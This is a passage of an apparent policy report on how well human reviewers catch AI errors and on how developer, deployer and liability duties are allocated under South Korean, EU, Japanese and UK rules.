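The warning had little effect, because professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Professionals who worked without AI tended to favour women, while those with the fair AI showed no such preference and those with the generic AI discriminated against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about equally in all three groups, so the fair AI didn't remove that influence.

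The participants often rejected the AI's advice, but they did not single out discriminatory advice for rejection. Even when the AI clearly graded one applicant higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found a related pattern in experiments on public-sector decisions. According to a summary by the website Human-AI Coevolution, their participants overrode an algorithm when other evidence contradicted it, but selectively followed advice that matched ethnic stereotypes.

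In the Joint Research Centre experiment, the researchers paid the professionals according to how well a chosen applicant had performed, and most would have earned more by always following the AI, including the discriminatory one. This limits what the experiment shows about whether people can spot discrimination. It better measures whether they will act against it when their pay depends on something else. Real recruiters face the same pressure. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, Gaudeul and colleagues found that the interviewees put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

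### Wrong advice from a chatbot

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 125 caseworkers at non-profit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for food benefits, which have complicated rules. The researchers gave them 45 difficult multiple-choice questions. A control group worked alone and got 49 per cent right. The others saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot, which was set to be right between 53 and 100 per cent of the time.

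Caseworkers with the best chatbots, which were right at least 96 per cent of the time, scored 27 points higher than the control group. But on the 35 questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, those who saw it got 18.5 per cent right, compared with 38 per cent for those without a chatbot. On the easy questions in this set, accuracy fell from 75 per cent to about 30, so many caseworkers who got these wrong would probably have got them right alone. Their impressions of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its true accuracy.

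The caseworkers also rejected good advice. With the best chatbots they scored about 76 per cent, which was better than they did alone but roughly 20 points lower than if they had copied every suggestion. However, the researchers had asked them not to look anything up, and caseworkers who can open the policy manual might be better at telling good advice from bad.

Evidence is mixed on whether training helps supervisors catch AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. According to NEJM Clinician, each doctor worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, but the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice for one group. The medical newsletter AI-Rx reports that doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9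 per cent, while those with flawed advice scored 14 points lower.

AI-Rx had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it can't support its conclusion that "this isn't an education problem". *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) did include a comparison group. It asked 236 cadets at the West Point military academy to identify a target, gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answers. The cadets were less prone to over-rely on the algorithm than 702 similar members of the public. Their training, which includes work with AI, may be the reason, but people who choose a military academy probably differ from the public in other ways too.

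Long experience helps people catch AI errors, but even very experienced people can miss many of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

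### Supervising a coding agent

A supervisor can read a chatbot's short answer in full, but has to decide how much of an agent's finished work to check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise an agent that wrote small computer programs. Some programs had a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. The researchers had told participants that a program could pass the checks and still be incorrect.

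Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the program at four or five out of five. Employers therefore can't find missed defects by asking supervisors how confident they are. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the defects and beginners 17 per cent, but experience with AI agents made no difference.

People easily noticed when the automatic checks failed visibly, and this briefly made them more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. These numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, people who supervise a good agent are likely to miss many of its hidden defects, because nearly all of the work they see will be correct.

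Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went on the repair itself, so a longer check isn't necessarily a better one. Successful participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing, presumably because they were reading or thinking. Measuring supervision by clicks and keystrokes could therefore reward people who miss defects.

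*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its output, and need to supervise it while it works. The coding experiment supports the first claim. It is less clear whether people catch errors more reliably while the agent is working, because there is little research on real workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments use artificial checking tasks.

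### Where review works

The most encouraging public-sector result comes from Colorado, where eight officials who decide unemployment claims tried an AI that drafts follow-up questions for claimants and employers. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the officials used the draft unchanged only 22 per cent of the time and almost never discarded it. Quality reviewers, without knowing who had written what, strongly preferred the edited versions to the AI's drafts. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

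The officials were fairly experienced, their managers had chosen them, and they had no backlog of claims. The researchers did not plant errors in the drafts, so the trial shows that people can improve a decent draft, which is easier than noticing a dangerous one. Overall, the AI improved neither speed nor quality compared with officials working alone. But even the officials without AI wrote better questions than the agency had originally sent for the same claims, perhaps because they tried harder in a trial or because nobody was rushing them.

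*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports another favourable result, from a trial in which pathologists' accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 0.6 per cent of observations. That figure includes all the cases where the AI was right, so it doesn't show how often the pathologists resisted wrong advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, whereas five of the nine used paid online workers with little reason to care about the outcome. Expertise can't fully explain the difference, though, because the recruiters in Italy and Germany and the caseworkers in Los Angeles were also professionals.

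Supervisors' means of checking the AI seem to matter as much as who the supervisors were. The Los Angeles caseworkers could check the chatbot only against their own memory. An independent source, such as the text of the rule, would have let them test its answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Reviewers could also make a preliminary decision before they see the AI's, an option Green considers promising.

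Time and workload affect whether supervisors catch AI errors, because checking takes effort. In an experiment cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people labelled data with AI help and corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra work. In homeless services, *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) found that how often staff override depends on available capacity.

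Supervisors also need to find out when they were wrong. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first round. The researchers then showed them their results, and in the second round they fixed 18 of 35. Practice may explain part of this improvement. Most supervisors never get such feedback, and the recruiters and lenders complained about this. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

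### How many errors get through

Suppose an AI system decides 10,000 benefit claims a day and gets 2 per cent of them, or 200, wrong. A reviewer needs three minutes per claim and catches 60 per cent of the errors they see. For the last row of the table, suppose also that the agency can pick out the riskiest tenth of claims and that these contain half of the errors.

| Scheme | Hours of review a day | Errors seen | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
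|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every claim | 500 | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| Review a random 2 per cent | 10 | 4 | 2.4 | 197.6 |
| Review the riskiest 10 per cent | 50 | 100 | 60 | 140 |

Full review would take more than 70 people working seven hours a day, and 80 wrong decisions would still get through. Managers could save most of the money by cutting each check to 30 seconds, but if the reviewers then caught only 20 per cent of the errors, 160 would get through.

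The table also leaves out the reviewers' own mistakes. If they wrongly reversed 1 per cent of the 9,800 correct decisions, they would add 98 new errors to the 80 they missed. The agency would then make 178 wrong decisions a day, compared with 200 if nobody checked them. Such reversals seem plausible, given the caseworkers who ignored good advice.

Checking a random 2 per cent sample of claims stops almost no errors, but it can show the agency how well its system is working. Over 20 working days, reviewers would check 4,000 claims and catch about 48 of the 80 errors among them. That is enough to notice if the error rate doubles, and perhaps if one group of claimants suffers most of the errors. The agency would still estimate the error rate at 1.2 per cent instead of 2 per cent, unless it knew what share of errors its reviewers miss and corrected for it.

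### Redesigning, testing or dropping individual review

Some researchers want to keep human reviewers but change the organisation around them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls oversight "an organisational design problem before it is an interface one". *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the full report on the hiring and lending experiment, recommends guidelines on when to override the AI, data for reviewers on their own performance and biases, and monitoring of outcomes across many decisions. These measures fit the evidence on what helps reviewers, but they take up some of the staff time that the AI was meant to save.

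Another proposal is to test human supervisors the way developers test systems. While the AI Act was still a draft, an article in The Parliament Magazine argued that the Act should make such tests compulsory. It cited the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving car hit in 2018. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes when it alerted its operator, 0.2 seconds before the collision. That warning was clearly too short, and a test could have shown how far an operator's attention drifts in 20 minutes.

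A test before adoption can overstate how well supervisors catch errors, as the Colorado trial perhaps did, and their behaviour can change later. Judges in Kentucky at first changed their decisions in response to a risk tool's recommendations but then drifted back to their old habits, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Agencies should therefore repeat the test during normal work where this is safe. A benefits agency, for example, could mix fictitious claims with real ones and count how many bad decisions its reviewers approve.

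The most radical option is to drop individual review where it doesn't work. Green would let a trustworthy algorithm make most decisions that need little discretion, because too much human involvement could make them worse. Where a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, Green thinks people should decide without it. The Los Angeles results support leaving simple questions of fact to the algorithm, since the best chatbots did better alone. *AI Consilium* (2026), a review of trials of AI in diagnosis and patient care, also gives some support for less human involvement, reporting that doctors with AI did not automatically outperform the AI alone.

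An agency that dropped advance review could spend the time on appeals. In the illustration, 500 hours would give 1,000 claimants half an hour each with an official who can change the decision. That might correct more errors than a three-minute check of every claim, but only if the people with wrong decisions appeal. Green warns that many won't have the means or knowledge to appeal, and that a remedy may come after the harm. The agency would still have to sample decisions for errors, especially among claimants who seldom complain.

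## How duties are divided between developers and deployers

A recruiter who reads only the top 20 of 400 applications is unlikely to discover that the ranking software marks down everyone with a gap in their CV. The company that built the software could find this out in an afternoon by scoring the same CVs with and without the gap. But it may not know that this employer hires nurses, many of whom have taken years off to raise children, or that the employer's recruiters read only the top 20. Seeing how much harm the fault does therefore takes both the developer's knowledge of the system and the deployer's knowledge of the setting.

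Dividing the duties also gives everyone an excuse. The developer can say that its instructions told customers to review the rankings. The employer can say that it bought the software from specialists who said they had tested it. If the software runs on a general-purpose language model from a third company, that company can say that it never sold a hiring tool. These statements may all be true, but they don't help the applicant ranked 230th.

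### South Korea's division by stage

South Korea's AI Basic Act places its duties for high-impact AI on both developers and deployers without dividing the duties between them. The science ministry's guidelines divide them on the principle that each company handles the stages of the system's life that it controls. The table summarizes the division as Eichen describes it.

| Duty | Developer | Deployer | May the deployer adopt the developer's measures? |
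|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Finds and treats risks from design, data and training | Finds and treats risks in the actual setting, using complaints and incidents | Yes |
| Explanation | Documents how the system works and what data trained it | Plans and publishes how users can get an explanation | Yes |
| User protection | Handles data lawfully, designs for safety, tests varied scenarios | Tests in the actual setting, prevents unintended uses, handles complaints | Yes |
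| Human supervision | Designs the criteria and tools for stepping in | Applies the criteria and keeps the ability to pause or disable the system | No |
| Documentation | Keeps its own file | Keeps its own file | No |

Developers and deployers are supposed to share information with each other. The developer gives the deployer its risk records and trains the deployer's staff to recognize common errors. The deployer trains the end users and passes complaints and error reports back to the developer, which should use them to improve the system. This is a sensible way to handle divided knowledge, but it works only for errors that somebody notices, and a recruiter who never opens an application won't notice that the system misjudged it.

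Some of the duties are hard for a small company to meet. Both developers and deployers should appoint people with technical, legal and ethical expertise, who are independent of the development team, to oversee risk management. Unlike a bank, a start-up with five engineers probably doesn't already employ such people.

The division in the table also comes from guidelines that aren't binding. The Act still places all five duties on both companies, so a deployer that had done everything in its own column couldn't be certain that a court would accept this as enough.

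### Relying on the developer's work

The last column of the table comes from the Enforcement Decree, which is binding. If the developer has already taken measures for risk management, explanation or user protection, and the deployer hasn't materially modified the system, the deployer may adopt those measures and be treated as compliant. Without this rule, each company offering a service on the same system would have to repeat that work.

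Eichen reads the rule as only a partial exemption. The guidance doesn't explain "adopt", but a deployer apparently has to build the developer's measures into its own procedures and add whatever its setting requires. The rule probably helps deployers least with explanation. The guidelines ask the developer for technical documents and the deployer for a plan that tells users whom to ask and what they will be told, so the developer may have no such plan for the deployer to adopt.

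The deployer remains responsible for supervision and documentation in every case. A developer can supply a stop button and a list of warning signs, but not the person who supervises the system, such as a loan officer. The documentation has to show what the deployer itself did, which another company's records can't do.

This division of duties depends on the deployer getting the developer's documentation. Eichen advises deployers to ask for it early. A large bank can make it a condition of the purchase. A small firm that buys access to a foreign company's model on standard terms has much less leverage, and if the documentation never arrives, the firm has to do the work itself with less knowledge of the system than the developer has.

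### When a deployer becomes a developer

A South Korean deployer that makes a significant change to an AI system also becomes a developer and takes on the duties of both roles. The test is how far the system still resembles the original. The guidelines consider whether its purpose or use has changed and whether the original developer could have foreseen the change. They give the example of a company that becomes a developer by integrating a general-purpose model into a high-impact system.

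That is the right result for a hiring tool. The company that trained the general model can't test how it ranks nurses, because the vendor wrote the scoring instructions and the company has never seen them.

Foreseeability is harder to apply. If a model company advertises its product as good at reading CVs, it can foresee that somebody will build a hiring tool on it, and the tool's vendor could argue that its change was therefore not significant. But the vendor still controls the scoring, so it would be odd if the model company's advertising relieved the vendor of the duty to test.

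Under the guidelines, companies that train the most advanced models have separate safety duties, including quarterly risk assessments and a report to the ministry within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident. Another company may take on these duties if it substantially modifies the model, for example by retraining a third or more of its parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) or integrating it with high-impact AI. Read literally, the integration example would give a ten-person vendor of hiring software the safety duties of a company that trained a frontier model. The vendor could report incidents but couldn't examine how the model was trained, so the ministry should drop or narrow that example.

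### Employers and hospitals as "users"

An employer that buys ranking software and runs it on its own applicants appears in neither column of the table and has none of the five duties. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), the Act does not cover users, who only receive AI products or services. A deployer has to provide an AI product or service to somebody else, which this employer does not do, so it is a user.

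The position of hospitals and banks is less clear. The civil society groups that criticized the draft decree counted hospitals and banks as users too. But Eichen thinks the duty to tell people about AI probably also applies to an operator that uses a high-impact system to provide a service, even if the customer never deals with the AI directly. On that reading, a hospital could be a deployer, because it provides a service to its patients. The employer is the clearest case of a user, because it provides no service to the people it turns down.

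The line oddly gives employers rights under the guidelines that job applicants lack. A deployer should let users suspend their use of the system, object to its decisions and ask for explanations, and should have a procedure for redress. In the hiring chain the user is the employer, so the employer can ask the vendor why the software ranked an applicant 230th, but the applicant can't. Article 3 of the Act states the principle that affected people should be able to receive a meaningful explanation, but it doesn't require any particular company to give one. South Korea's privacy law lets people ask for an explanation of a fully automated decision, but an employer could answer that the decision wasn't fully automated because a recruiter chose whom to hire.

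The better argument for excluding users is that vendors can change the software. That is a good reason to give vendors most of the work, but it doesn't explain why an employer should have no duty to tell applicants that software ranked them, which would take one sentence in a job advertisement. The exclusion isn't needed to spare a café owner who writes menus with a chatbot, because writing menus isn't high-impact and the café would have none of these duties anyway.

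The Act's wording may favour employers that build their own tools. It describes a developer as someone who "develops and provides" AI, and Shin & Kim note that the duties to give notice and label output don't apply to AI that an operator uses solely for its internal business. A conglomerate that wrote its own software to rank job applicants and never supplied it to anyone might have fewer duties than a start-up selling the same software, even if the conglomerate rejected far more people.

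### The European Union and Article 25

The EU's AI Act gives most of the duties to the developer, which it calls the "provider". The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, write technical documentation and instructions, design the system for human oversight, and put it through a conformity assessment before selling it. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent supervisors, ensure that any input data it controls are relevant, monitor the system, and tell the provider about risks it discovers.

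There is a good practical reason for this. If the provider corrects the penalty for career gaps, it corrects it for every customer at once, whereas 500 employers would each have to find the fault and work around it. But a rule that burdens providers gives companies a reason to avoid being one. A company could buy a system, alter it heavily and call itself a mere deployer. Article 25 prevents this by making a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

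- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract can allocate the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A recruitment agency that sells another company's ranking software under its own brand falls under the first. The second requires a "substantial" modification, meaning one that the provider didn't foresee in its initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. Suppose an employer retrains the software on its own hires from the past ten years, few of whom had career gaps. If the vendor designed and assessed the software for such retraining, the employer remains a deployer. If not, the employer has probably become the provider of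 a system that is now worse for applicants with career gaps.

The third situation could surprise employers, who are unlikely to have heard of the rule. If someone in a personnel office pastes 400 CVs into a general chatbot and asks it to rank them, the employer has given a general tool a high-risk purpose. On a natural reading of Article 25, the employer then has all the duties of a provider, including the conformity assessment, even though nobody has written any code. Few small employers could carry out these duties, so in practice the rule bans them from using a chatbot this way. That may be reasonable, since a personnel office has no means of testing the chatbot.

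Once the role has shifted, the original provider is no longer the provider of that system. It must still give the new provider the information, technical access and help it needs, unless it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can therefore avoid this duty by adding one line to its terms of use. That line should have no effect if the company's own sales material shows the forbidden use, which is the approach the European Commission's draft guidelines take to classification.

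Article 25 also requires a vendor that builds on another company's model to have a written agreement with that company about the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. The AI Act separately requires companies that supply general-purpose models to document their models' capabilities and limitations for those who build on them.

Dividing responsibility can be difficult inside one company too. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers this division for models that pose systemic risk, meaning risk on a very large scale. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the Commission's technology department, identifies four responsibilities that a model company must allocate: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that this management works. The company must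 also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. A vendor asking a model company about a fault is more likely to get an answer if someone there owns the risk.

### Japan's one group and three roles

Japan's AI Act gives developers and deployers the same duties. Article 7 groups companies that develop or provide AI products and services with companies that only use AI in their business. All of them are to try to make their business more efficient by actively using AI, and all must cooperate with government measures.

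Article 13 requires the government to prepare guidelines in line with international norms, which it did on 19 December 2025. They cover the proper development and use of AI in general and, like the Act, carry no penalties.

The roles become distinct only in the AI Guidelines for Business, which ministries have revised since 2024. An "AI developer" builds AI models and systems. An "AI provider" builds an AI system into a product or service and offers it to others. An "AI business user" uses the system or service in its work. Under the guidelines, the developer should attend to training data and bias, the provider should integrate the system safely and give clear information about its limits, and the business user should use it only as the provider intended.

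Unlike South Korea's Act, the Japanese guidelines also recognise "non-business users", people who don't use the AI in their work but may benefit or suffer from it, and say that business users should try to spare them unintended disadvantages. An employer therefore has some responsibility towards an applicant it rejects, but this is voluntary, so the applicant can't do much if the employer ignores it.

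### One hiring tool under three sets of rules

Suppose one company trains a general language model, a vendor builds a tool on it that scores job applications, and an employer uses the tool to rank 400 nurses. The table gives each party's most likely role.

| Place in the chain | South Korea | European Union | Japan (business guidelines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | AI developer | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | AI developer |
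| Vendor | AI developer and AI-using business operator | Provider of a high-risk AI system | AI provider |
| Employer | User | Deployer | AI business user |
| Applicant | Affected person | Affected person | Non-business user |

The same term can refer to different roles in different jurisdictions. In the EU, a "provider" is the company that builds the system, while in Japan it is the company between the developer and the user that turns the system into a service. A "user" in South Korea has no duties, but a "business user" in Japan has several voluntary ones. A vendor that sells in all three markets therefore needs a separate list of duties for each.

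South Korea, the EU and Japan all rely mainly on the vendor to find the penalty for career gaps before it sells the tool. In South Korea, the vendor should test the tool as a developer, using varied scenarios, and again as a deployer, in the actual setting. In the EU, it will have to check its data for bias once the delayed rules apply. Japan's guidelines recommend similar care. This agreement is encouraging because, of the three companies, only the vendor both controls the scoring and can compare results across many employers.

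The penalty for career gaps might come from the general model, which could have learned from its training text that gaps look bad. The vendor can't see inside the model, but it can measure the effect and correct the scores. It will have to measure again whenever the model company releases a new version, since the new version could make a fair tool unfair even if the vendor hasn't changed its own software. The vendor therefore needs a contract that obliges the model company to announce new versions.

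The EU, South Korea and Japan differ most in what they require of employers. In the EU, employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work, and must tell job applicants if the system helps decide on their applications. Rejected applicants can ask what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. South Korea's AI Basic Act places no such duties on employers, and in Japan, whether a rejected applicant gets an explanation depends on the employer's goodwill.

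Even the EU employer may never find the fault. It must monitor the tool, but its recruiters see only the applicants the tool ranked highly. It would have to review a random sample of lower-ranked applicants, and none of these rules clearly requires it to. The vendor could require this review in its instructions, which an EU deployer has to follow, but a vendor concerned about sales may be reluctant to do so.

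### The British argument about who should carry the burden

The United Kingdom has no general AI law that divides duties between developers and deployers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of MPs and peers, concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026) that powerful developers had far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers. Deployers often have fewer resources and aren't in the best position to spot risks or prevent harm. The committee wanted those best able to prevent harm to be responsible for doing so.

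The committee says in its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), that the British laws that could apply to AI do so mainly when somebody puts a system to use, which leaves the responsibility with users rather than designers. It therefore called for an AI bill and a regulator to enforce it. The bill would require everyone who designs, develops or deploys AI to take the care necessary to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights, with requirements that depend on their role and the gravity of the risk. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* that the committee thought the EU's AI Act "may provide a useful point of departure" for working out these duties.

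The committee also held that having a "human in the loop" doesn't by itself amount to meaningful human involvement. This affects the division of duties because a vendor can require in its terms that a recruiter review every ranking. If the recruiter then misses the good candidate, the vendor can blame the employer, even though the vendor's own software ranked that candidate 230th. Green warned of the same shift of blame in government.

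Technology companies gave the Joint Committee on Human Rights their views on responsibility before it reported. Ginny Badanes of Microsoft said that responsibility "follows meaningful control", according to the committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) of 25 February. Badanes said one would have to ask whether a mistake arose in the model, in its deployment, on a platform or with a malicious user. Rob Sherman of Meta wouldn't say what the right legal framework was, but expected a court to look at who had been in the best position to guard against the harm. Sherman imagined that most cases would involve several such parties.

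Microsoft is sometimes in the vendor's position. Peter Swallow, a Labour MP, asked how the company could control bias in its assistant Copilot when it runs on other companies' models. Badanes answered that Microsoft has more control over its own models, but puts the others through similar checks when it deploys them. So a company in the middle of the chain can do a lot of testing, at least if it is as large as Microsoft.

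For the hiring tool, "meaningful control" and "best able to prevent harm" would usually describe the same company. They can describe different companies when a developer gives up control of its model. Sherman told the committee that Meta makes models openly available so that anybody can examine how they work. Once a vendor has its own copy of such a model, the company that released it can't easily correct or withdraw that copy, so it has little control over it. That company may still have been best able to prevent the harm, by testing the model before release. The committee's principle, "best able to prevent harm", is better here, because otherwise a developer could avoid responsibility by giving up control of the model.

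Google put more emphasis on the professions. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* of January 2026, Baroness Kennedy asked who is responsible if an accountant uses AI and wrongly tells a client to pay £5,000 in tax. Alexandria Walden, Google's head of human rights, replied that the bodies that oversee tax advisers should issue guidance on AI for their field. She also mentioned that Google's assistant Gemini displays a warning about possible mistakes and links its answers to sources. These measures are reasonable for an accountant, who is paid to check the figures, but they do less for the client, who sees neither.

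The government's position in February was that existing law is broadly adequate. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that developers' and deployers' legal responsibilities are the same whether the technology is AI or an older statistical method (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). The department wrote in its submission, quoted in the same transcript, that "organisations deploying AI remain accountable for discriminatory outputs". Narayan stressed that privacy and equality laws apply to developers too, and that model developers have a distinct criminal liability over the creation of child sexual abuse material. Asked about gaps, Narayan described one that the government had found in online safety law, but had not seen a single review covering AI as a whole.

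A deployer shouldn't escape discrimination law by buying software, but the minister's answer doesn't resolve the committee's complaint. A nurse who suspects discrimination would normally bring a claim against the employer, which made the hiring decision. The employer would then have to turn to the vendor, and the vendor to the model company, each under a contract that its supplier may have drafted. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025) of 17 December, the barrister Louise Hooper said that contracts between businesses are "just left to the parties". She was also concerned about suppliers adding AI to existing products by default. An employer could become a deployer simply because its personnel software was updated.

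The deployer is sometimes stronger than the developer, contrary to what the committee assumes. When a large bank or a government department buys from a ten-person vendor, it can dictate the terms and may have more engineers than the vendor. And if the law put the whole burden on the developer, the employer would have little reason to look below the top 20. Grading the duties by role, as the committee proposes, avoids both problems, provided that every role keeps some duties, which the employer's does not in South Korea.

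The government was due to answer the report within two months. Privacy International, a campaign group, says in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline has passed without any commitments. For now, British companies divide these responsibilities largely among themselves, through contracts to which the nurse in 230th place is not a party. The law firm A&O Shearman reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on English law and technology, expects contracts to remain the main way of allocating liability for AI.

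## Who is liable when an AI system causes harm

Contracts can divide a loss between companies, but they don't settle whether an injured outsider gets compensation. Suppose a clinic uses an AI agent to order repeat medicines, which a supplier posts to patients. Every Monday the agent draws up a plan and a nurse approves it. One week the plan covers 60 patients and includes an instruction to find an equivalent for anything out of stock. The supplier has no hydroxyzine, an allergy medicine, so the agent orders hydralazine, which has a similar name but lowers blood pressure. Because the nurse has already approved the plan, the agent doesn't ask again. A patient takes the tablets, faints and breaks a hip.

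The clinic had a human supervisor, but that doesn't determine who pays for the injured hip. A regulator enforces the duty to supervise, whereas compensation depends on liability law, most of which is much older than AI. A clinic can injure somebody even when it supervises its AI agent exactly as the rules require. It can also break the rules without causing the injury, for instance if the nurse was away that Monday but would have missed the mistake anyway.

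### What the patient has to prove

There are three main types of liability, and they differ in how much the patient has to prove:

- **Fault liability:** the patient must prove an injury, that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the injury.
- **Product liability:** the patient must prove an injury, that a product was defective (less safe than people are entitled to expect), and that the defect caused the injury. The manufacturer pays even if it was careful.
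- **Strict liability:** the patient must prove an injury and that it came from something the defendant answers for by law. Neither carelessness nor a defect matters.

Lawyers often call product liability a kind of strict liability because it applies whether or not the manufacturer was careless. But someone injured by an AI agent must still show that the agent was defective, and may need its logs, its test results and an expert who can interpret them.

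Causation is also difficult to prove. If a well-tested agent would confuse two medicines once in 10,000 orders and the clinic's agent does so twice in 10,000, half of the clinic's mix-ups would have happened even with the better agent. The patient can't show that the better agent would have prevented this particular mix-up.

### Japan's reliance on fault

Japan's Cabinet Office lists the "blurring of the locus of responsibility" as a risk of agentic AI and is still examining who should be responsible for the damage it causes. Meanwhile, existing law applies, and *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026) gives the fullest account of how. Japan's economy ministry (METI) finished the guidance in April after consulting the public on a draft. The guidance makes no new rules, and courts are free to disagree with it.

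Under Japan's Civil Code, a defendant is negligent if they could have foreseen the damage and failed in a duty to avoid it. Under product liability, the injured person doesn't have to prove negligence, but in Japan it covers only movable goods. It therefore applies to an insulin pump with AI inside, but not to an ordering agent that consists only of software.

METI divides AI into two categories by how people use it. With "assistive" AI, a person makes the final judgement and must take as much care as they would without AI. In one of the ministry's examples, a delivery driver hesitates at a narrow road that the AI has labelled the "optimal route", but takes it because the schedule is tight and delays bring penalties. The vehicle runs off the road, damaging a customer's goods. METI thinks the driver would probably be at fault, in which case the delivery company would have to pay as the employer.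 The AI company would be unlikely to owe anything because it had told the delivery company that drivers must check the road. A court in Fukushima reasoned similarly in 2018, when it rejected a motorist's claim against the makers of a navigation system for scratches on a car.

With "substitutive" AI, no person makes the final judgement, so a court can't assess whether someone took care in making it. METI draws on cases from Japan's Supreme Court about cash machines that paid out to people using someone else's bank card or passbook. The court considered whether the bank had taken care over the system as a whole. An organisation that uses substitutive AI must likewise build and run a careful process, but it has no duty to correct every wrong output.

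To count as substitutive, an AI system must bring benefits that would be hard to get with a person involved. The whole process, including any human checks, must also be at least about as accurate and safe as a reasonable person's work. METI considers most AI in use today assistive.

This is a sensible way to treat machines that work too fast for anyone to watch. But if the clinic's agent qualified as substitutive, and both the clinic and the vendor had been careful, the patient could recover nothing from either. Fault law has always left some accidents uncompensated, and there may be more of these as organisations hand more decisions to machines.

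The patient also needs evidence, most of which the companies hold. A Japanese court can order a company to produce documents, but the company may object that they contain trade secrets. Courts sometimes presume negligence instead of requiring the patient to prove it. In 1996, the Supreme Court held that a doctor who ignores the precautions on a medicine's package insert, and whose patient is harmed as a result, is presumed negligent unless the doctor had a good reason. A court might similarly presume that a clinic was negligent if it ignored the vendor's instruction to check every substitution. METI warns, however, that such presumptions are exceptional and that courts can't simply apply them to AI.

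METI says it is still difficult to specify each party's liability for AI agents case by case, so the Cabinet Office has much left to examine. The working group on legal reform may not address this question, because it focuses on AI that could endanger lives rather than on who pays for a single injury such as a broken hip. According to 日本時事新聞, the group was due to meet for the first time on 28 October 2026, and its work will feed into a government summary at the end of the year.

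### The EU's product liability rules

European patients will find it easier to claim against the vendor. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product. The directive's recitals class the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, according to DataGuidance's summary, *EU*. While it controls the software, a manufacturer can also be liable for a faulty update or for failing to supply a security update (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

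The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. Courts can order a company to present its evidence in an understandable form. According to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a review of national legislation by the law firm Reed Smith, courts can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

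The directive covers only some kinds of harm. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, an official summary, it applies only to damage suffered by natural persons, so the clinic can't use it to recover its own losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) adds that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable for injuries to people but not for money they lose. The directive therefore helps the patient with the broken hip, but not someone whose bank wrongly refuses a loan or an applicant whom hiring software ranks 230th. Much of the harm from AI that worries lawmakers is financial, and victims still have to rely on contracts, discrimination law or national rules on fault.

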